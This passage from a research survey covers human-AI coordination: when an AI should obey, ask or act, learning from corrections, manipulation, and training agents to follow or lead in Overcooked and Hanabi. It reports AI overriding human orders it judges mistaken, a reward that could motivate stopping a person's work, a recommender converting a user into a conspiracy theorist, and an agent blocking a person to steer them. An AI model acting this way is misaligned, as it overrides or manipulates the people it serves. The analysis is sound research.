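If the AI always asks, a person on the old system has to refuse in case the code is new, so they also reject old code that would have worked. The average payoff is then 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove that one party can safely make every decision if the other can pass on everything it has observed. Partial remedies are less reliable. In some of their games, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a little information, makes the best AI ask less often. The soup kitchen has the same structure, since each cook may know something the other doesn't and neither can speak.

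### When the person gives the wrong order

Over many decisions, an AI can learn enough about a person to notice their mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a human gives an order in every round, and the robot obeys or does something else. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The weights are the human's preferences, which the robot has to infer. The human usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

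Suppose a person prefers tomato soup but, in ten orders, asks for onion soup twice by mistake. An obedient AI makes two unwanted soups, while an AI that has learned the preference makes none. Milli and colleagues prove that if the AI's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of the person's preferences never does worse in expectation than blind obedience, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The advantage is eventually largest with the most error-prone people, but it takes longer to appear because their orders carry less information. The AI also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

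A wrong model of the preferences can reverse this. For example, the AI's model might have a single feature, points per minute, on which onion soup scores 3, tomato soup 2 and mixed soup 0. Onion soup is best if the person wants points, and mixed soup is best if they want to avoid them. No weight on this feature makes tomato soup the single best choice, so the AI will treat every order for tomatoes as a mistake, however often the person repeats it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features had more ways to explain an order, so they obeyed more, but they still reached the full advantage in the end.

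Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to have the robot test its own model. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten rounds in their simulation). For each order, it works out which preferences would make that order most probable, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under them. If its model is complete, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on the preferences it has inferred. This robot did better than one that skipped the test when its model lacked features, and just as well when its model was complete. The test can fail to detect a missing feature if the model can explain each early order without it.

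As a safeguard in the remaining cases, *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) adds that the user who gave the command should be able to override the machine's objection.

Milli and colleagues treat mistakes as random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. The cook who overlooked the long walk orders tomatoes every time, and so does the cook who dislikes onions. An AI will make tomato soup for both if its model includes taste, and onion soup for both if it doesn't. To tell the cooks apart, the AI needs other evidence, such as the answer to a question.

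### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Questions take up the person's time, a cost that the off-switch game leaves out. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives a rule that includes it. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft system that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. The expected utility of acting is

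EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form, and the system picks the option with the highest value. Each option's value is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best choice changes where the lines cross.

Horvitz gives no example utilities, so the ones below are only illustrative.

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
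|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Acting is worth 0.4 + 0.6p, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.80, and act when p is above 0.80. If p = 0.6 for an email that mentions lunch next week, asking is worth 0.86, acting 0.76 and doing nothing 0.64.

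The thresholds depend on the situation. On a larger screen, an unwanted calendar window gets in the way less. If that raises the utility of acting wrongly from 0.4 to 0.6, LookOut should act as soon as p passes 0.67. If the user hates interruptions, and every question lowers their utility by more than an extra 0.15, asking is never the best option, and LookOut should go straight from doing nothing to acting at p = 0.5.

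LookOut could also do less when it was uncertain. If it couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Users wanted more time to read long messages before any help arrived, so LookOut waited longer when the message was longer.

When an AI fills in an appointment, it takes the initiative to support a plan the user probably already has. The same rule covers leading if p is the probability that the person would prefer the AI's plan if they knew what the AI knows. This is harder to estimate because the person's behaviour so far is evidence for the plan they are already following.

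### Helping first and accepting corrections

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by starting to help and watching for corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this in a version of the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house but can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change. The assistant can move, place blocks, break blocks or stay idle, but it can't ask questions.

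When Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the assistants built almost nothing. Most of their early blocks were wrong, so training mainly taught them to leave the house alone. In the AssistanceZero method, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to choose a move. With a simulated builder, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's block changes from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating a human helper built about 3%.

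The assistant can help more with tasks that require less knowledge of the person's plan. Once the person has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out, but it has little chance of guessing the final decorations. It also learns from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. In a study, real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

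Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the PPO assistant only for its own blocks, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this reward could be dangerous because it may give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting and being corrected. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to simulate the user's answer to a possible question. REVOIR asks only if the answer would improve the result enough to justify the user's effort. A question has no value if its answer wouldn't change what the assistant does next, even if it would remove a lot of uncertainty.

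In simulated cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Language models played all the users, so the results depend on how well the models imitate people's answers and patience.

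*The Oversight Game* (2025) lets an AI choose between acting and asking throughout a longer task. Although the AI has no built-in uncertainty about what the human wants, it learns from its rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when doing so is safe.

Acting first is a good way to learn only if mistakes are easy to correct. In the soup kitchen, the person can ignore an unwanted onion while it's on the counter but can't take it out once it's in the soup.

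### When leading becomes manipulation

An AI that steers people towards better plans might still be manipulating them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation using four factors. The first is incentive, meaning that the system's training rewards it for changing the person. The second is intent, which they define without assuming the system has a mind. A system has intent if it behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. The third is covertness, the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and the fourth is harm. They also cite Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities".

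Leading involves the first two factors by design, as when A steers B towards the higher payoff in Stone and colleagues' table, so whether it counts as manipulation depends mostly on covertness and harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. They also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. By that standard, an AI that puts an onion on the counter is making an offer, but one that drops it into the pot while the person is away comes closer to coercion, because onion soup is then the only soup worth finishing.

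One reply to the objection is that any visible action influences a partner. If the AI fetches a second tomato, it makes tomato soup more likely, and if it stands still, the person may take that as agreement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make a similar point against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them. A program that chooses maths exercises is useful only because it changes what students believe, and people can also ask to be influenced.

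This reply refutes the case for banning influence, but it doesn't justify every way of leading. A person can see the onion on the counter without realising that the AI is trying to change the recipe, so a visible action may still have a hidden purpose. Openness is not a complete test either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the European Union's AI law, calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

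The objection is harder to answer when influence changes what the person wants. Assistance games usually treat θ as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it change, and gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one counts as −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. If the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, and more than two rounds remain, its best policy is to convert him.

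In the table, A also accepted an early loss for later gains, but those gains came from a better joint action, whereas the system gains by changing the standard by which Bob judges it.

Holding the system to Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even after he lost interest. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. Some encourage influence that people may not want, and others are so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many situations. We may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which preferences should count, since the same numbers could describe someone who learns to enjoy exercise.

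Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Bob would reject the change in advance but approve of it afterwards.

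## Simulation studies: what standard training teaches an agent to do

In the theory so far, the agent starts with a description of its partner, such as a best responder with a one-move memory or a person whose orders are sometimes wrong. Most agents that play Overcooked or Hanabi start without such a description. Reinforcement learning trains them by strengthening whatever behaviour earned reward in practice games, so they pick up their habits of following and leading from the partners they practised with.

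### Practising with copies and with imitations of people

An agent in self-play never has to find out what its partner is doing, because the partner is a copy with the same plan. Self-play works well in competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why it can fail in cooperative ones. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that earns it 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it heads for a branch worth 8 because it expects its partner to make the best choice there. If the partner makes a mistake, they get 1, the worst possible result.

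Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play on each of the five original Overcooked layouts, then paired them with one another.

| Layout | Standard self-play: with a copy | With the other agents | Self-play from varied starts: with a copy | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
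| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The last column suggests that most of the low scores in the third column come from agents meeting unfamiliar situations, rather than from clashes between conventions. For the second round of training, Gessler and colleagues recorded situations that arose when different agents played together, and started self-play games from them. The agents still practised only with their own copies, so they couldn't learn one another's conventions. But they got used to such situations, and that was enough to more than double the cross-play score in Counter Circuit. When people play with the agents from 2019 and leave plates on several counters, some of the agents stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, neither following nor leading.

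In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training an agent with an imitation of a person as its partner. They recorded about 16 games between people on each layout and used behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a person did in each situation. They then tested the agent with a second clone, built from separate recordings. The agent scored far higher with this clone than agents trained by self-play or in a group of learning agents. It usually did better with real people too, though by less. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent adapting to how the human plays.

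An agent trained this way learns to follow a typical player. It has little chance to learn about leading, because the clone picks each move from the current state of the kitchen and has no memory of the agent's earlier attempts to influence it.

### Practising with a population

Recording people is expensive, and in 2021 *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), a method that doesn't need such recordings. The designer trains several pairs of agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and saves copies along the way. The finished agents supply a range of conventions, and the half-trained copies stand in for less skilled players. A new agent then practises with partners drawn at random from this collection. FCP agents scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with a human clone, whether they were tested with unfamiliar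 agents or with people.

Different random starts often lead to the same convention, so later methods reward variety directly. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) gives the population a bonus based on the entropy of its average policy, which is high when its members choose different actions in the same situation. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues using clones of human players, MEP averaged about 110 points on Counter Circuit and FCP about 94. The two scored nearly the same on Coordination Ring.

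Sriraman and colleagues point out that each member of these populations keeps to one convention and leaves its partner to adapt. Suppose a full game of matching onion soups is worth 300 points, a full game of matching tomato soups is worth 200, and mixed soups are worth nothing. An agent paired with a cook that only makes tomato soup gets 200 points by joining in. If it spends the first tenth of the game trying to switch the cook to onions, it loses 20 points and gains nothing, because this cook never switches. Training therefore teaches the agent to stop trying to change its partner's convention.

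The same would happen if tomato soup were worth only 50 points a game, since 50 is better than nothing. The agent learns to adopt whatever convention its partner uses, however poor. In the break-even calculation for Stone and colleagues' table, p, the probability that the partner adapts, is zero here, so leading is never worthwhile, however many rounds remain.

The agent has learned how best to play with its practice partners, but it will play the same way with a person who would gladly have switched. If that person needed a tenth of the game to switch, leading would have earned 270 points. In simulations by Sriraman and colleagues, agents trained in the standard ways often settled for the first convention they found, even when an adaptive partner could have used a better one. Their method, ConventionPlay, adds practice partners who can switch.

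This argument assumes that training finds the best response to the population, but it may not. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-round game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point for guessing the number, loses a point for guessing wrong, and scores zero if he passes. He learns the number after each round.

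If each number has its own signal and all 24 possible codes are equally likely, Bob can pass the first time he sees each of three signals, work out the fourth by elimination, and score about 13. A Bob who ignores what earlier rounds revealed can do no better than pass every time and score 0. Ni and colleagues found that as they added more Alices to the population, a single Bob trained with all of them struggled to adapt and drifted towards one fixed way of playing. Such an agent plays tolerably with most partners but doesn't even follow reliably.

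### The cook who only wants tomatoes

An agent can follow only the plans it has learned to recognise. On the Distant Tomato layout, where onion soup is the faster recipe, Yu and colleagues found that every FCP practice partner had learned to make only onion soup. The agent trained with them ignored a partner who was fetching tomatoes and dropped onions into the same pot, which made the soup worthless. It had never trained with a partner that made tomato soup, so it didn't recognise the plan. The partner could see this as a stubborn attempt to lead, although the agent wasn't trying to change anyone's plan.

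More random starts would not have solved this, because every partner in the population was trying to maximise the game's score. Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some practice partners a private reward instead:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Each φ records whether an event has happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and each weight w is random. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes will cook them no matter how many points they earn. Yu and colleagues trained many such partners, discarded those that behaved alike, and filled half of the final population of 36 with ordinary MEP partners. The agent still tried to maximise the game's score.

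With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent averaged 278 points, while agents trained by FCP, MEP and a similar method averaged between 16 and 23. With human partners, when a pot already held some tomatoes, the HSP agent correctly added another tomato 1.41 times on average, and the other agents never did. The HSP agent added an onion by mistake 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. Learning to follow tomato cooks hardly lowered its score with people who preferred onions. It scored 340 with them, and the other three agents scored between 325 and 344.

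HSP makes an agent follow a wider range of people, but it doesn't teach the agent when to stop following. Yu and colleagues prove that a suitable private reward can reproduce any human strategy that doesn't adapt, and they leave adaptive partners to future work. An HSP agent will therefore make tomato soup even for a cook who chose it only because they overlooked the long walk.

### Newer ways to train a follower

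By 2026, researchers were using FCP and MEP mainly as baselines for newer methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a task in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the goals. Agents trained with self-play, FCP, MEP or one of two later methods scored 942 to 990 with copies of themselves, but only 77 to 236 with agents from separate training runs. Kang and colleagues' method penalises practice partners for going near certain states, so each must find another way to do the task. Its agents scored 982 with copies and 957 with separately trained agents.

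Other replacements for standard training change the agent more than its partners. Ni and colleagues sort the population into groups whose members play well together, train a specialist for each group, and have the agent infer which group a new partner resembles. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) trains one network to choose among several skills and another to carry them out. The second network gets extra reward for making the skills differ, because otherwise they tend to converge on one dominant behaviour.

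All three methods make an agent better at recognising a partner's plan and fitting in with it, but they give the agent little reason to lead. Ahmad and colleagues, for instance, keep the partner's policy fixed throughout each practice game.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

An agent can try to avoid conventions that a stranger would be unlikely to share, rather than learn many conventions. Two influential methods in Hanabi take this approach.

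Other-Play, the 2020 method behind the lever game, relies on symmetries, which are changes of labels that leave the game the same. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself for which the program has shuffled the colours, and it maximises its average score over all the shuffles:

maximise E_φ[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

Here φ is a random shuffle, and J is again the expected score. If the agent starts using "red" to mean that the newest card is playable, its partner may see that hint as "blue". The code then fails and training discards it, while a rule that treats all colours alike survives. The designer has to list the symmetries in advance, which is easy in Hanabi but harder in Overcooked, where the symmetries depend on the layout.

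Off-Belief Learning (2021) controls how the agent interprets what its partner has already done. At the first level, the agent reads past moves as if someone had made them at random, so it learns from a red hint only which cards are red. It learns to play as well as it can on that literal reading. At the next level, it reads past moves as if the first-level agent had made them, so it can infer, for example, that a teammate who points out a card probably wants it played. Agents trained separately build their interpretations from the same starting point, so those interpretations are usually compatible.

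Both methods prepare an agent for partners with whom it has no prior agreements, but many Hanabi players follow detailed conventions. Under the H-group conventions, for example, players call their oldest unhinted card the "chop" and discard it by default. A hint that touches the chop can mean "keep this", while the same hint on other cards means "play this". An agent couldn't work out this rule from symmetry or from reading hints literally, and a partner who relies on it will keep misunderstanding an agent that doesn't know it.

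Chirra and colleagues measured the effect with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program written by Hanabi players that follows H-group conventions. The bot averages 21.1 points out of 25 when paired with a copy of itself. Agents trained to the fourth level of Off-Belief Learning averaged 23.8 with one another, but only 5.2 with the bot.

### Kitchens where the cooks must agree on a code

In the six test layouts of OvercookedV2, only one cook can see the current recipe. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so partners who misunderstand each other can finish with a negative score.

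The layouts differ in how the cooks can share the recipe. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that displays it, which deducts 5 points. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out during the game what a signal means. Demo Cook has neither the button nor this feedback, so the informed cook has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

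Agents trained by self-play invented codes such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner who didn't know the code, they stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong soup. Starting games from varied situations had helped a lot in the original kitchen but was not enough here. Other-Play usually did better than plain self-play but still scored close to zero on the layouts that need a new code. FCP scored low but above zero on every layout, and Gessler and colleagues note that a larger population might have helped it. They concluded that the field needed new algorithms that could adapt during play.

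### Policies written as code

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could already do this. They gave each model the coding tools its developer supplies, such as Codex or Claude Code, and two hours to write a program that plays the game. The model received the rules and could run games in which its program played with itself, but it had no internet access and couldn't read the game's source code. The researchers told it to prepare for independently written partners and to treat self-play scores only as a check on basic competence. The finished program played without further help from the model.

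Each model did this six times, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions, and the resulting programs then played with one another. The table compares the average cross-play scores of two of the models with those Gessler and colleagues reported for earlier methods.

| Layout | Self-play | Self-play, varied starts | Other-Play | FCP | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
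| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also beat every earlier method on all six layouts. Programs written by models from different companies worked well together.

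In one program for the Test-Time layouts, written by Claude Fable 5.1, the informed cook signals a recipe by putting markers on certain counters and then watches the pot. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps, or the other cook starts with the wrong ingredient, the program tries another arrangement of markers, up to four times in a game. In another program, by GPT-6 Astra, the cook at the pot can also adjust: if its partner changes the signal after cooking has begun, the program treats the change as a correction and can put the unwanted soup aside.

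Another Fable program divides the work differently. A cook who has soup ready but can't read any signal puts an empty plate on a shared counter, so that the partner who knows the recipe can fill it with the right soup and pass it back. If nobody takes the plate, the cook eventually picks it up again. In this report's terms, the cook tries to lead by making an offer that is easy to withdraw, and yields if the partner doesn't respond.

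These habits developed without anyone supplying a training population. The experiment log for one Fable program shows that the model wrote its own alternative partners, found that some couldn't read its signal, and added the rule for changing the signal. It then tested the rule with partners that moved at half speed, to check that it wouldn't mistake a slow partner for a confused one.

Earlier in 2026, Hayler and colleagues reported that language models coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners even in simple games. They tested older models, such as GPT-5.2, which wrote any programs in a single attempt. Chirra and colleagues' results overturn that finding for the strongest current models and suggest that both newer models and revision explain the difference. With a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra beat the best earlier method in nine of ten test environments. Revising the program after trial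 games raised cross-play scores above those of the first submitted version in all 30 comparisons, which covered three models. The weakest of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, still averaged only 8 and 4 points on the Test-Time layouts after revision.

The models might have read about these layouts during training, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six, and no model could draw one exactly. On two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed, pairs of programs that Astra had written separately averaged 66 and 77 points, compared with 31 and 36 for agents trained by self-play. When the researchers instead asked for the highest self-play score, stronger models wrote more specialised programs, with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

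### Hanabi with and without agreed conventions

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave some of the models a written description of the basic H-group conventions. They tested the programs with the Will-Hanabi bot and with two bots from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), both trained on more than 147,000 games played by people.

| Two-player agent | With separate runs of the same method | With the AH2AC2 bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
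|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with an entropy bonus | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, H-group conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, H-group conventions | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Hybrid, based on Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

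Reading the conventions raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot by more than five points, almost to the score the bot gets when playing with itself. Reading them didn't help with the AH2AC2 bots. An agent therefore needs to know both which conventions its partner uses and how to follow them.

In three-player games, Astra's programs completed the finesse in 32% of the turns that allowed it when they had the conventions, and never without them. The Will-Hanabi bot completed it in 48%.

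Code was weaker than earlier methods at the rest of the game, perhaps because it is hard to write rules for everything a long series of hints implies. The hybrid in the last row combines the two. It is a neural network that learns by self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the program's choices:

L = L_SP + 0.2 L_CE

L_SP is the standard self-play loss, and L_CE is large when the network gives a low probability to the move the program would make. Training on the program's moves pushes the network towards H-group conventions, while self-play improves the rest of its play. The hybrid scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot scores with a copy of itself.

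### What cross-play leaves out

Chirra and colleagues say that high cross-play between separate runs of one training method is necessary for coordinating with strangers, but not sufficient. An agent that can't work with agents from other runs of its own method is unlikely to work with a person. But separate runs can also share habits that outsiders don't have. In the Hanabi table, self-play with an entropy bonus has the highest score in the first column and the lowest in the second.

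Bots that learned from people are a better test, but they are still imitations. Yu and colleagues found that the clones commonly used in Overcooked covered only a narrow range of human play. A bot with a fixed policy also can't get tired of an agent that keeps changing its signals.

These scores also don't show whether an agent can tell when to lead. In the Test-Time layouts, the cooks need to settle on the same code, and which one they choose matters little. An agent could do very well there and still go along with a person's slow recipe for an entire game. Every score counts soups or cards, so none would show that the person had wanted something else.

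## Simulation studies: training agents to probe, lead and yield

An agent that practises only with rigid partners learns that leading never works. To learn when leading works, it needs experience with partners who sometimes change their plans. In early projects, agents got this experience from repeated meetings with one partner or from recordings of people playing together. Three projects from 2026 instead changed the practice partners or the reward.

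### Earlier work on learned influence

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied partners who change strategy between meetings. Their example is a self-driving car that has to slow the traffic around it before a construction zone. The first time the car brakes for no obvious reason, the driver behind slows down too, but the next time they meet, the driver goes round it without hesitating. Over many meetings, the car does better if it earns the driver's trust first and slows gradually when it needs to.

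Their method, LILI, learns to summarise the last meeting in a few numbers that predict what will happen in the next one. These numbers represent the partner's strategy. A policy then chooses actions based on them, and training maximises its reward over many meetings instead of one. The agent is not directly rewarded for influencing its partner, but it learns to do so because its behaviour in one meeting affects which strategy it will face in the next. Xie and colleagues also tested LILI on two robot arms playing air hockey. The opponent aimed away from the spot where the agent had last blocked, so the agent learned to draw shots towards the places it could defend best.

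LILI learns by trial and error, which is a problem if the partner is a person. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by training agents only on recordings of people playing Overcooked with each other. The players mostly responded to their partners and rarely tried to influence them, so the recordings contained few examples to copy. But an agent could combine pieces of different games. In one game, a player changes their mind and leaves a plate on the counter. In another, a player picks up a plate because it is close. From these, the agent can learn that putting a plate beside someone may get them to serve the soup.

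Hong and colleagues then changed what counted as a good result, for example by doubling the reward for soups made only of tomatoes. People playing for the ordinary score had no reason to prefer tomatoes, so the agent had to steer them, and Hong and colleagues report that it could. The agents also estimated the person's strategy to try to change it for the rest of the game. An agent might block the way to the onions until the person stopped going for them and then step aside, which is closer to coercion than putting a plate beside someone.

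### Partners who can follow some conventions

ConventionPlay, which Sriraman and colleagues published in its full form in October 2026, gives the agent practice partners that can switch between some conventions but not others. To find out which conventions exist, the researchers first train 30 to 40 agents by self-play from different random starts, have them all play with one another, and record the scores in a cross-play matrix. Suppose four of these agents make soup, and a full game is worth 300 points for matching onion soups and 200 for matching tomato soups.

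| | Onion cook 1 | Onion cook 2 | Tomato cook 1 | Tomato cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Onion cook 1** | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| **Onion cook 2** | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tomato cook 1** | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| **Tomato cook 2** | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A clustering program puts agents with similar rows in the same group, and each group counts as one convention. The program doesn't need to know what onions are, because it looks only at how well the agents score together. In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, Sriraman and colleagues state the idea formally. Two policies π and π′ from the same convention satisfy

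J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

and two policies from different conventions satisfy

J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ

where ε is small and δ is larger. In other words, members of one convention score nearly as well together as the weaker of them scores with a copy of itself, while members of different conventions score clearly worse.

The researchers next build the adaptive partners. For each one, they pick at least two conventions, but never all of them, and train an agent to play as well as it can with agents that follow those conventions. In a kitchen with three recipes, one such partner might be able to make onion or tomato soup but not mushroom soup.

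The final agent practises with both the rigid agents and the adaptive ones, without knowing which kind it has met. If it settles for the first convention that works, it misses points with partners who could have used a better one, but if it insists on the best convention, it scores badly with partners who can't follow it. Training therefore favours an agent that tries a valuable convention, watches the response, and yields if the partner doesn't switch.

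ConventionPlay looks for the best convention its partners can already follow, without teaching them anything new. The master's thesis *From Following to Leading* (Li, 2026) instead examines how an agent could steer a partner who is still learning, by modelling how that partner learns.

### What probing costs and what it gains

Sriraman and colleagues tested ConventionPlay in three games. In the matrix game, two players each choose one of eight actions in each of 20 rounds and score when their choices match. In the rendezvous game, they move around a plane and score by meeting at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, two workers build an object by one of five methods, such as welding or riveting. Only one can hold the object at a time, and changing tools is slow, so one worker should prepare the next tool while the other works.

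Each game has one version in which all conventions are worth the same, one in which some are worth more than others, and one in which each has a different value. Sriraman and colleagues summarise the results for the two unequal versions as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with rigid ones. The table compares ConventionPlay, using spectral clustering, with the highest-scoring of seven alternatives in each case. Scores are scaled to the range possible in each game.

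| Game and payoffs | Rigid partners: best alternative | Rigid partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best alternative | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, some better | 41.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| Matrix game, all different | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous, some better | 66.0 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 72.6 |
| Rendezvous, all different | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
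| Task-Relay, some better | 81.3 | 74.3 | 53.8 | 75.1 |
| Task-Relay, all different | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Some results don't fit the summary. With rigid partners, ConventionPlay scored 9% less than the best alternative in the fifth row, but no lower in the fourth and sixth. With adaptive partners, it scored between 7% more than the best alternative, in the first row, and nearly four times as much, in the last. When the researchers changed the clustering method to matrix factorisation, its score with rigid partners in the last row dropped to 31.1, about 30% below the best alternative.

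Comparing ConventionPlay with a different winner in each column understates its advantage. In the second row, the best alternative with adaptive partners was CoMeDi, which scored only 29.0 with rigid ones. Fictitious Co-Play had the highest score with rigid partners but only 24.0 with adaptive ones. A designer choosing between these two without knowing which kind of partner the agent will meet would have to accept one of these weaknesses.

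Sriraman and colleagues paired the agents with a rigid partner that always played the least valuable action in the matrix game, to see how they probe. ConventionPlay kept trying more valuable actions for three to six rounds before it yielded, while most of the other agents matched the partner within one to three rounds. Those extra attempts take up a large part of a 20-round game, but they hardly lower the average score because each lost round with this partner was worth little.

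Another measure divides the score with each partner by the highest score possible with that partner, so that a partner with a poor convention counts as much as one with a good convention. With rigid partners in the version where every action has a different value, ConventionPlay reached 86% of the possible score and Fictitious Co-Play 95%. Most of the score lost to probing is therefore lost with partners who use a poor convention and can't change it.

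The researchers also tested ConventionPlay with partners who could adapt only for the first few rounds and then repeated their last action. ConventionPlay had no advantage when partners could adapt only very briefly, and its advantage grew as they had longer to adapt. As in the break-even calculation for Stone and colleagues' table, leading is worth more when there is time to use the better plan.

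### When both partners wait

Followers can fail even when every convention is equally good. In the equal-payoff version of Task-Relay, an agent trained with SyKLRBR scored 87.6 with rigid partners but only 8.6 with adaptive ones. According to Sriraman and colleagues, the two workers kept making non-committal moves while each waited for the other to choose a method. ConventionPlay scored about 83 with both kinds of partner. Fictitious Co-Play also scored 83 with adaptive partners here, but its score dropped to 14.5 when every method had a different value.

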